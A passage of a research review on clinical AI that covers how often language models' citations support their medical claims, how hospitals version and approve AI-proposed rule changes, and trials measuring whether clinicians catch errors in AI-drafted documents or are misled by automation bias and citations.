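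| Xu and colleagues (Clinical Harness) | Valid inputs and a registered skill | Required for high-risk decisions | Proposal |
| Alu | A passage that supports each claim | No approval step | Proposal |

### Real, relevant and supporting sources

All these designs need a way to judge whether a source justifies a change. Suppose an AI proposes stopping metformin at an eGFR of 28 and cites a journal article. The article may not exist, or it may be about an unrelated topic. It may also discuss metformin and kidney disease but give advice only on starting the drug, in which case it is relevant but doesn't support the order. The instruction in metformin's label to stop the drug below an eGFR of 30 does support the order.

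*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) counts a passage as supporting a claim only if it states or implies the whole claim. A passage that merely concerns the claim is classed as insufficient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* also considers whether the source is adequate for the intended action, given its date and the patients it covers. For example, metformin's pre-2016 label would have supported an order based on creatinine, but it would be the wrong source today.

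Hashes cannot answer these questions, so a reader or a second program has to.

### How often the sources support the claims

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, an early test that uses an AI judge to compare each statement in an answer with its sources. The judge agreed with a consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. Models without web access gave working links 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with a search engine did not invent links, but nearly half its answers contained a statement its sources did not support.

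The 2025 version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 questions. Between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The rate for whole answers is higher because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer.

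In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) distinguished invented sources from real ones that fail to support the claim. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 40 medical questions under seven citation instructions. Software looked up each citation in PubMed, the index of biomedical articles, and a small AI model compared the claim with the article's title and abstract. With standard citation styles, 45% to 53% of GPT-5's real citations did not even partially support the claim.

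When the researchers asked for PubMed article numbers, every number matched a real article, but 85.7% of GPT-5's citations failed to support the claim. For example, one citation for a claim about emollients was to an article on imaging in keyhole surgery. A hospital system that checked only whether each source existed would have accepted all of these citations. The exact rates are less certain, because the judging model was right only about three-quarters of the time on a benchmark of similar questions, and an abstract may omit support that appears in the full article.

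Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, ran a larger comparison in September, with 14 models and 222 synthetic questions. Each model received the same sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked each quotation against the guideline text, allowing small formatting differences, and an AI judge decided whether the quotations supported each whole claim. On 70 sample cases, the judge agreed closely with two of the authors, who had not seen its decisions.

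| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most failures in the stronger models came from incomplete quotations. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but left out the starting week. When an AI searched the sections each model had read for the missing support, it found enough to raise Claude Opus 5's result from 37.1% to 85.1%, as the last column of the table shows.

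A hospital could therefore add this search before a draft reaches the clinician, and return any claims that still lack support. Newer models may need this search less. However, the test was favourable because the guidelines were known to contain the answer to every question, and a fully supported claim can still be wrong for the patient.

#### When support requires an inference

A cited source may support a claim only if the reader makes a further inference. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians checked 300 cited claims, half from a model trained only to reach correct answers and half from one also trained to cite faithfully. They found that 29.9% of the first model's claims were unsupported, compared with 5.2% of the second's. The sample deliberately included extra suspect claims, so these rates don't represent ordinary use, but they suggest training can improve citations considerably.

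The physicians and the AI judge disagreed mostly about inferences. In one case, a source advised against a drug when eGFR was below 30, and the model concluded that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and the AI judge accepted 68%. The same reasoning would fail for metformin at an eGFR of 41, because the label has separate advice for values between 30 and 45. For orders that depend on a threshold, a hospital has good reason to require a source passage that covers the patient's value.

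#### Checking against the patient's record

A guideline can support a general claim without showing that it applies to this patient, so *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks AI-written clinical text against the patient's own EHR. Its dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), contains labelled statements from summaries of hospital stays. For the metformin order, this kind of check would compare "eGFR 28" with the laboratory results, and SourceCheckup's check would compare the advice with the drug label.

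Both methods depend on how software divides the text into statements. *FactEHR* compared AI models on this task using 2,168 notes from three hospital systems. Gemini produced relevant, accurate statements, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. If the software fails to extract "chronic kidney disease" from a note, it won't check that diagnosis, and the note may appear better supported than it is.

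*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to the medical search tool OpenEvidence. In blinded comparisons, physicians rated a specialised clinical tool above its competitors for source quality and verifiability, among other criteria. These ratings rank the tools but do not measure what share of the tools' claims the sources support. AI judges generally picked the same winner, but their ratings differed systematically from the physicians'.

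### Changing a rule for every patient

Guidelines, which hospitals use to justify shared rules, contain citation errors too. Jin and colleagues ran their checker on 57,000 cited statements from guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. It flagged about 5% as contradicting their source. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32 as errors, 17 of them about whether a treatment works. An AI could quote such a guideline accurately and still carry its error into an alert for every patient in the hospital.

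As early as 2023, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to suggest improvements to existing alert logic. Clinicians rated its suggestions as relevant but scored them low for acceptance. Later designs focus more on how a hospital should control such changes.

ClinGuard gives each rule an identifier, a version number, an owner and a list of approvers. The earlier proposal to show the metformin warning below an eGFR of 45 instead of 30 would create a new version of the rule and leave the current one in place. Clinical Harness would do the same for a change to a model, prompt or knowledge base, and would identify everything that depends on the changed component before release. Tracking these changes matters because a new prompt can change an AI tool's advice even when the written rule stays the same.

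The hospital then tests the new version on past cases. ClinGuard requires this test to check both what the change would newly allow and what it would newly block. Suppose 60 metformin patients had an eGFR below 30 last year, and another 400 had one between 30 and 44. The warning would have appeared for 460 patients instead of 60. For the additional 400, the label's advice differs between starting and continuing the drug, so the committee might ask for two different warnings.

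Past cases can also show when an edit would stop a warning from appearing. If the AI's edit replaced the code that identifies an eGFR test, and one laboratory still used the old code, the alert would stop working for that laboratory's patients. For an order set, the hospital can count past patients who were allergic to a proposed default antibiotic. For a dosing limit, it can look for unusual doses that specialists ordered deliberately and that the new limit would have blocked.

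Both ClinGuard and Clinical Harness would then run the new version on live data without showing its output to clinicians. This can expose missing fields and unexpected values, but it cannot show whether doctors would follow the warning or dismiss it. To learn that, the hospital needs a limited release in which someone counts how often doctors override the warning and reads their reasons.

Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, give a sample specification for an AI tool that recommends drug doses. It names a clinical safety committee as the authority and requires both the medical director and the head of information security to sign before a new version goes live. The specification is an illustration, not a working hospital system. It requires only that each recommendation cite at least one source from an approved collection, so a recommendation could pass by citing a relevant passage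 that does not support the dose.

A signature can show who approved a rule, but that person may not know enough to judge it. A pharmacist can assess the threshold, while an informatics specialist can check which laboratory codes the rule reads. Both should sign, and each signature should cover the rule, its evidence and its test results. They should also examine the change separately, so that they are not both misled by the same page, as the signers were in the Bybit theft.

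The hospital also needs a quick way to restore an earlier version, and ClinGuard and Clinical Harness both include plans for this kind of rollback. Somebody on call should have the authority to do it without convening the committee, since a faulty alert or dosing limit can affect patients all night. Approved rules also need a review date, or a hospital may keep a rule like the old creatinine limit long after the evidence has changed.

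Rollback does not undo orders that clinicians signed while the faulty rule was active. ClinGuard records which version of each rule applied to each decision, so a hospital could use its log to find the affected patients. A clinician would still have to review those patients' orders, and for some patients the drug would already have been given or withheld.

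## Experiments on whether reviewing clinicians catch errors

A clinician's approval protects a patient from a faulty AI draft only if the clinician notices the fault. In October 2026, researchers posted a preprint on medRxiv about a trial that measured whether doctors in a paediatric emergency department noticed such faults. They randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to two groups, according to Yesil Science's *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (2026). Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from standard templates. For the other group, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a doctor reviewed and signed.

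The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The model had made 22 additions that nothing in the chart supported, and the doctors removed 18 of them. It had also expanded 22 abbreviations into the wrong words, and the doctors corrected only 6. Of these 44 errors, 20 reached the signed record.

A language model can easily expand an abbreviation wrongly. In an example from outside the trial, "ARF" can stand for acute renal failure, acute respiratory failure or acute rheumatic fever. All three read naturally in a sentence, but they call for different treatment.

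The assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, but only 58 of those records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%. The trial took place at one hospital and did not follow the children's health after discharge, and 36 of the 153 children are missing from the analysis. The detection rates are also uncertain because there were only 22 errors of each kind, although chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 18 against 6.

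### Errors planted on purpose

In ordinary care, nobody knows beforehand which drafts are wrong. Some researchers therefore plant errors themselves and look for them in what clinicians approve.

Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians received 18 messages with drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors.

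Epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians dealt inadequately with the errors, with the range presumably reflecting differences among the four errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies unedited. Medical Economics described the missed mistakes as critical. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced mental effort. These figures do not show whether the physicians would have made fewer errors if they had written the replies themselves.

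In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model or ignore it. The researchers put serious clinical errors into the model's advice on three of the cases for one randomly chosen group. That group's diagnostic reasoning was less accurate than that of the group with unaltered advice.

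In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that every physician in this trial had received the training. The trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the effect, but it does not show that training is useless. The trial also had no group working without the model, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from following bad advice.

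Physicians may also distrust a suggestion without being able to improve on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered cases, saw a model's response and answered again. The study found that when the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, although they tended to rate such responses as neutral or poor. This is weak evidence of harm, because the estimate is very imprecise and a physician who rightly ignored bad advice would also have left her answer unchanged.

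Google's g-AMIE study (2025) tested a review process closer to one that a clinic might adopt. An AI system interviewed simulated patients but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It sent a summary, possible diagnoses and a draft care plan to a primary care physician, who could edit them before anything reached the patient. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other physicians did the AI's job under the same restrictions. Across 60 scenarios, the decisions that began with the AI's drafts were better. The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who do not normally work under such restrictions. It also cannot separate the quality of the AI's drafts from the quality of the physician's review.

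### Mammograms with false suggestions

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published a now-standard medical experiment on it. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had prepared themselves. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

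| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly. Sánchez warns against treating these figures as estimates for routine screening. Real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient's care depended on the readings in the experiment. Rarer errors would give readers fewer chances to be misled but might also make them less watchful.

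Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A senior doctor who signs a resident's draft may therefore be misled in much the same way as one who signs an AI draft. To find out whether AI drafts have made sign-off less safe, a hospital should measure how many errors passed through review before it introduced the drafts.

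### What reviewers notice and what they miss

A doctor who has just treated a patient will probably question an invented statement in the AI's draft, such as a mention of an X-ray she never ordered. Song, Park and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, found one such invention in 50 AI drafts prepared at a hospital in Seoul. The draft listed a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited it removed the claim, and the least experienced physician left it in.

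A wrong substitution is harder to spot because the draft has a well-formed medical phrase where the original note had an abbreviation, so a reviewer who reads for sense finds nothing missing or odd. This is a likely explanation for the result in the emergency department, though the reported figures do not test it. Structured data can contain the same kind of error. If a nurse dictates a temperature of 39.2 and the software records 37.2, the field is filled and the value looks normal.

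Clinicians can also miss larger fabrications if the text is well written. Yesil Science's *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (2026) describes a trial in which acute care physicians were willing to act on research abstracts that an AI had made up.

To catch an omission, a reviewer has to know what should have been there and then look for it in the chart. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of online discussions among clinicians, gives an example from inpatient rehabilitation. A patient arrived from a hospital with an AI-generated discharge summary that was well written and listed the medications started. It did not explain why the doctors had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers or a particular dose of an anticonvulsant. It also did not say whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. The receiving clinician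 could notice these gaps because she needed the answers. The doctor who signed the summary may have already known them, and so may not have noticed they were missing.

Omissions are at least as common as inventions in some AI drafts. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examines summaries that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote of 100 emergency visits. Of these summaries, 47% left out relevant clinical information, 42% contained something invented and 10% contained an inaccuracy. Most of the errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale up to 7, but three scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. The omissions were concentrated in the history and physical examination, and the inventions and inaccuracies in the plan. A reviewer short of time could therefore compare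 the history and examination with the chart and check the plan for unsupported claims.

Song and colleagues were less concerned about omissions. They found six in their 50 drafts. Physicians writing by hand had left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, so the team concluded that these details were probably unimportant. That may be right, but physicians and the model could also both overlook important details. The team checked whether editors had removed the invented splint but did not report whether they had restored the omitted items.

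The outdated metformin order is an example of omission. A doctor who checks each statement in Monday's draft against its source will not find Wednesday's result.

A reviewer may even miss more with an AI's help than without it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included a high number of AI errors. But if the effect is real, reviewers may treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that there is nothing to find.

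### Why counting edits is misleading

A high edit rate does not prove that clinicians read drafts carefully, though a hospital may take it as proof because edits are easy to count. In the emergency department, doctors edited 83% of the drafts but left 20 of the 44 counted errors in the record. They may have changed wording instead of correcting errors, or fixed one error and missed another in the same document.

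The results from Biro and colleagues also show that counting edits overstates how many errors reviewers catch. For each faulty reply, 65% to 75% of the physicians failed to adequately address the error, but only 35% to 45% sent the reply unedited. By subtraction, between 20% and 40% edited the reply without adequately addressing the error.

A low edit count is also hard to interpret, because the drafts may have been good or nobody may have read them. Song and colleagues compared the wording of edited notes with the AI drafts and with notes the same physicians had written by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited notes had an overlap of 0.83 with the drafts and 0.69 with the handwritten notes. Most of the physicians had polished the draft rather than writing their own account of the case. This saves time, but anything the draft omitted is likely to be missing from the final note.

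Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays, half of them with summaries drafted by GPT-4o-mini. Twelve doctors who did not know who had written each summary would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with minor changes, compared with 70% of those by clinicians. These approval rates may also overstate accuracy, because a doctor who cannot see a wrong substitution will approve it.

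To measure how well clinicians catch errors, an evaluator has to identify the errors in the draft and check which remain in the signed version. Yesil Science recommends that hospitals audit their records by comparing the model's original output with the final document. Hospitals would also need to check the chart, because comparing only the two texts cannot reveal information missing from both.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in working clinics, takes a similar approach to advice. The researchers first judged the quality of the model's advice when it raised a serious alert. They then recorded whether the clinician had followed the advice fully, partly or not at all, and asked an expert panel whether that decision was justified. Together, these measures distinguish clinicians who reject bad advice from those who reject good advice, whereas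 a simple override rate would count both the same way.

### When review makes a draft worse

Besides failing to fix errors, reviewers can introduce them into a correct draft. The strongest argument against requiring sign-off on every change is based on this risk. Song and colleagues provide some of the evidence.

The team trained a small language model on 592 discharge cases from the Seoul hospital. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 other cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians then rated the handwritten notes, the raw drafts and the edited drafts without knowing which was which.

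| Average rating out of 5 | Handwritten | Raw AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The edited notes were still better than the handwritten ones on every measure, and the median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. For patients who had needed a specialist's opinion, the raw drafts were also more useful than the edited ones.

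The losses are small, at 0.11 points for completeness and 0.07 for correctness, and they may not be real. The raters saw each raw draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and might have come to recognise it. When the team reanalysed only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise, but the other differences from the raw drafts were no longer statistically significant. That analysis used far fewer ratings, so it could have missed a small effect. The raters also agreed less on correctness than on anything else. Half a minute of editing doesn't seem to have improved the accuracy of these notes and may have reduced it a little.

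A trial in Kyoto had the opposite result. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) asked 17 physicians in an eye department to write discharge summaries and referrals for six invented patients. Eight edited drafts from a language model, and nine wrote the documents themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, the edited summaries scored 7.8, those written without a draft 6.9, and the unedited drafts 6.0. For referrals, the scores were 8.0, 6.8 and 5.3.

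Only one specialist rated each case in Kyoto, so it is unknown how closely another would have agreed. Two of the five raters had also written the fictional records, and the department had helped develop the software. Even with these limitations, the 2.7-point gain from editing the referrals is hard to dismiss.

Differences in the drafts probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. The Seoul model was trained on hundreds of local notes, and its drafts needed little correction, while the Kyoto system used a small general model to fill in templates. The Kyoto physicians also took longer. By the trial's own estimates, they spent about six minutes on each edited summary and nearly four on each referral, though these documents were probably longer than the Seoul notes.

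The effect of review on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right to begin with. Let A be the share of drafts that are correct, C the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and S the share of correct drafts that she spoils:

`accuracy after review = A(1 − S) + (1 − A)C`

Suppose a reviewer fixes 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of correct ones. If the AI is right 60% of the time, she raises accuracy to 69%. If it is right 90% of the time, she lowers accuracy to 88.5%, because there are few wrong drafts to fix and many correct ones to spoil. To improve accuracy in that case, she would have to fix wrong drafts at more than nine times the rate at which she spoils correct ones. Planted-error experiments are designed to measure how often reviewers fix wrong drafts and provide little information about how often they spoil correct ones.

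#### AI systems that outperform physicians

In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so the physicians who used it evidently did not adopt much of what it got right. The researchers suggested that these physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

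The gap has since widened. In October 2026, Microsoft AI published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The results suggest that a physician approving the system's answers would often be judging a diagnosis she could not have reached herself. They do not show how accurate she would be in that role, because they compare the system with physicians.

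Physicians may also reject good advice too readily. Medical Economics reports on the argument that human review can make medical AI less accurate. The argument relies partly on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Proponents of the argument blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to override software even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. A reviewer can show both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, if she accepts drafts that read well and rejects those that contradict her first impression.

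Their other concern is that reviewers will lose the skill they need. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. They found adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. A change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall, and nobody has shown that the lower rate lasts. But if it does, a rule that relies on clinicians to catch an AI's errors will work less well the longer they use the AI.

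### Reasons to keep sign-off

Defenders of sign-off can reply that most of this evidence comes from simulations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of AI diagnosis have used fixed written cases. The people who write these cases choose what to include, remove most of the irrelevant detail and make sure there is an answer. A real chart contains copied errors, missing results and sometimes another patient's documents. A system that gets 83% of written cases right may do much worse on real charts, which would leave its reviewer with more to correct.

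The same objection applies to much of the evidence that reviewers miss errors. The physicians in Biro's and Qazi's experiments knew that no patient would be harmed, and might have been more careful in their own clinics. The emergency department trial is harder to dismiss because its doctors were signing the records of real children.

Trials in real care have so far mostly tested whether clinicians do better with AI than without it, rather than whether they catch its errors. Clinicians often do better with AI. In the primary care trial with the serious alerts, experts reviewed 2,000 visits. Clinical officers (clinicians who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors) were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71) when they had the model's help. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women that Sánchez reviews,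 radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and had 44% less reading to do. Neither result shows whether the AI would have done better or worse without the clinician.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked and decide within seconds whether it is suspicious, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this idea directly, though it fits the results. If it is right, sign-off would work better for a dose or a laboratory value than for a broad assessment of the patient.

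The case against review is also weakest for the changes that can do the most damage. Editing in Seoul affected how complete discharge notes were, not whether a pharmacy supplied the right drug. Ratings and average accuracy weight errors roughly equally, so a reviewer who stops one fatal overdose but makes ten notes slightly less complete lowers the average while doing far more good than harm. A hospital could therefore only spot-check some low-risk text and keep individual approval for orders, diagnoses and shared rules.

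Sign-off is also needed because someone has to answer for the change. If a patient's metformin is stopped by mistake, the patient can question the doctor who signed the order, and a medical board can discipline that doctor. Neither is possible with a language model. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol, who recommends that clinicians record their reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI's advice, and that these reasons go beyond the fact that the AI gave it. Such a record would be more useful after an error than a signature alone.

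Accountability alone does not justify making a clinician approve every item. A hospital could instead accept responsibility for a tool, test it regularly and compensate patients it harms. Holding individual doctors responsible for a kind of error they reliably miss will not make the error easier to see. In the emergency department, stopping the model from expanding ambiguous abbreviations would probably have been more effective than reminding doctors to check them.

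The best argument for keeping a clinician involved is that she may know things that are not in the record. The metformin patient might tell her that he has been vomiting for two days, which could explain the low eGFR, or that he stopped taking the tablets a month ago. An AI that read the chart perfectly would still get the order wrong. In the Seoul and Kyoto studies, physicians worked from past or invented charts and did not see a patient as part of the task, so they had little chance to contribute such knowledge. The results are therefore better evidence of how well doctors catch errors from written material alone than of how well they catch them just after examining a patient.

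An approval screen could make better use of what the doctor knows. Before she signs the order to stop metformin, the screen could prompt her to record whether the patient has been ill or dehydrated and whether he is still taking the drug, then save her answers with the order. An AI that listens to the visit may pick up some of this information, but not what the patient told a nurse in the corridor.

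## Experiments on whether showing the evidence improves review

An approval screen can also show the source passage for each statement in a draft, so the clinician doesn't have to search the chart for it. This might help her catch more errors, or catch the same ones in less time, but it might also just make her trust the draft more. Few studies separate these effects, and we found no trial that compares how many errors clinicians miss with and without source links.

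### Clicking through to the source

In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a screen on which every sentence of an AI-written summary is a link. Clicking a sentence opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. The 46 participants ranged from medical students to attending physicians. Each spent about half an hour on a video call, reading summaries of invented patient charts and thinking aloud.

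They gave the screen an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 answered 9 or 10 out of 10, and 6 answered 6 or less. Several said that the links saved time and made the summary easier to trust.

These are opinions about the screen. The team did not time the checks, measure whether participants noticed unsupported statements, or give anyone a version without links for comparison. A doctor who clicks on three statements, finds them supported and trusts the rest may rate the screen highly even if an unchecked statement is false. The participants were volunteers, and all three authors hold shares in the company that makes the product. The sessions ended in January 2024, but the paper did not appear until September 2026.

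How the software finds each source is another reason for caution. It converts sentences into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, then picks the sentence in the note that is most similar to the summary sentence. If the similarity score is at least 0.70, it labels the match "verified". But similar sentences can contradict each other. "Continue metformin unless eGFR falls below 30" shares most of its words with "Stop metformin because eGFR fell below 30", and only the second supports an order to stop. The screen also shows just one source sentence, even when the summary draws on several.

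*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) had already compared reading with and without links, though with lay readers. Twenty people answered questions about medical notes that came with AI summaries, some of which contained errors that GPT-4 had actually made. With links between phrases in the summary and passages in the note, readers answered 70% of the questions about these errors correctly, compared with 12.5% without links. They also took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. Their confidence was about the same with or without links.

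Clinicians would probably gain less from the links, because they can read a medical note without help, and some of the contradictions were subtle mainly to people who can't. The questions also steered readers towards the faulty passages, whereas a doctor about to sign a draft has no such guidance. When experts had corrected the summaries beforehand, the links made a smaller difference (90% correct with them, 75% without), which could be due to chance.

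It isn't clear that links save clinicians time either. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases, with charts of the patient's data beside the text. The physicians found this layout useful for checking individual sections, but their total review time did not fall, because they still felt obliged to check everything.

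### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The most informative experiment with physicians used medical questions rather than patient records. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an AI system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions.

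For every question, the physician first chose an answer alone. She then saw CORA's answer with its sources and had to rate whether each source supported that answer. She could keep or change her own answer only after rating all the sources. She was instructed to judge the support separately from whether she thought CORA was right.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. The table covers the cases where the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

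| Before and after seeing CORA's answer | Physician thought a source supported CORA | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA, physicians made better decisions if CORA was right and much worse ones if it was wrong. In 15 of the 23 cases in the lower left cell, a physician started with the right answer but changed it after reading the sources. Chanda and colleagues suggest that many of the sources that seemed to support CORA were about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

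The size of the effect is very uncertain because the bottom row has only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who finds CORA's answer persuasive may then see more support in the passage than is there, so her rating could be a result of being persuaded and not the cause. Because every physician saw citations, the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse with CORA's answer alone. They may also have corrected some answers just because they had a second look at the question.

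Experiments on explanations had similar results. These explanations show how the AI reached its advice, for example through written reasoning or a heatmap over the part of an X-ray that influenced it. In *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported that heatmaps did not protect clinicians from the advice of a deliberately biased model. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Practising doctors may do better because they have more knowledge to help them resist a plausible argument, but the physicians who used CORA were mostly specialists who had finished their training.

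Citations can also reassure people who never look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 members of the public put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how much they trusted the replies. They trusted replies with citations more, even when the citations were random web addresses taken from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 replies, and checking meant only holding the mouse over a number to see the address. Those who checked tended to trust the reply less. Doctors have more at stake than these participants did, but they also have more drafts to review.

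### A false source with a valid hash

Opening the source helps only if the reader can judge whether it is credible. The study of fabricated research abstracts mentioned earlier, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, tested this ability in 20 emergency medicine and trauma surgery physicians at four German hospitals. According to Yesil Science, each physician read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations.

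The physicians said they would act on 31 of 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of 40 false ones, but the sample is small enough that chance could explain the difference. They rated the false abstracts about as highly as the accurate ones for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. They were answering a survey, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. In practice, a doctor might look up the full paper or ask a colleague before changing her practice.

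If an AI tool cites one of the false abstracts to justify a higher antibiotic dose and the clinician signs, the signature and every hash will still verify, because evidence binding does not check whether a source is true. Once somebody discovers the fabrication, the hospital can trace the affected orders through its evidence lists, as it would after a corrected laboratory result, but by then some patients may have taken the wrong dose.

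Software can catch the crudest cases by looking up each source in an index such as PubMed before the clinician sees the draft. The lookup has to tolerate small errors, since 3.0% of the 7,676 chatbot citations examined in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) led to real studies but got details such as the author or year wrong. The software also has to check whether each article has been retracted. Labenbacher and colleagues found that freely available AI tools could not reliably detect or flag retracted papers, so this check should use a list of retractions instead of relying on the model.

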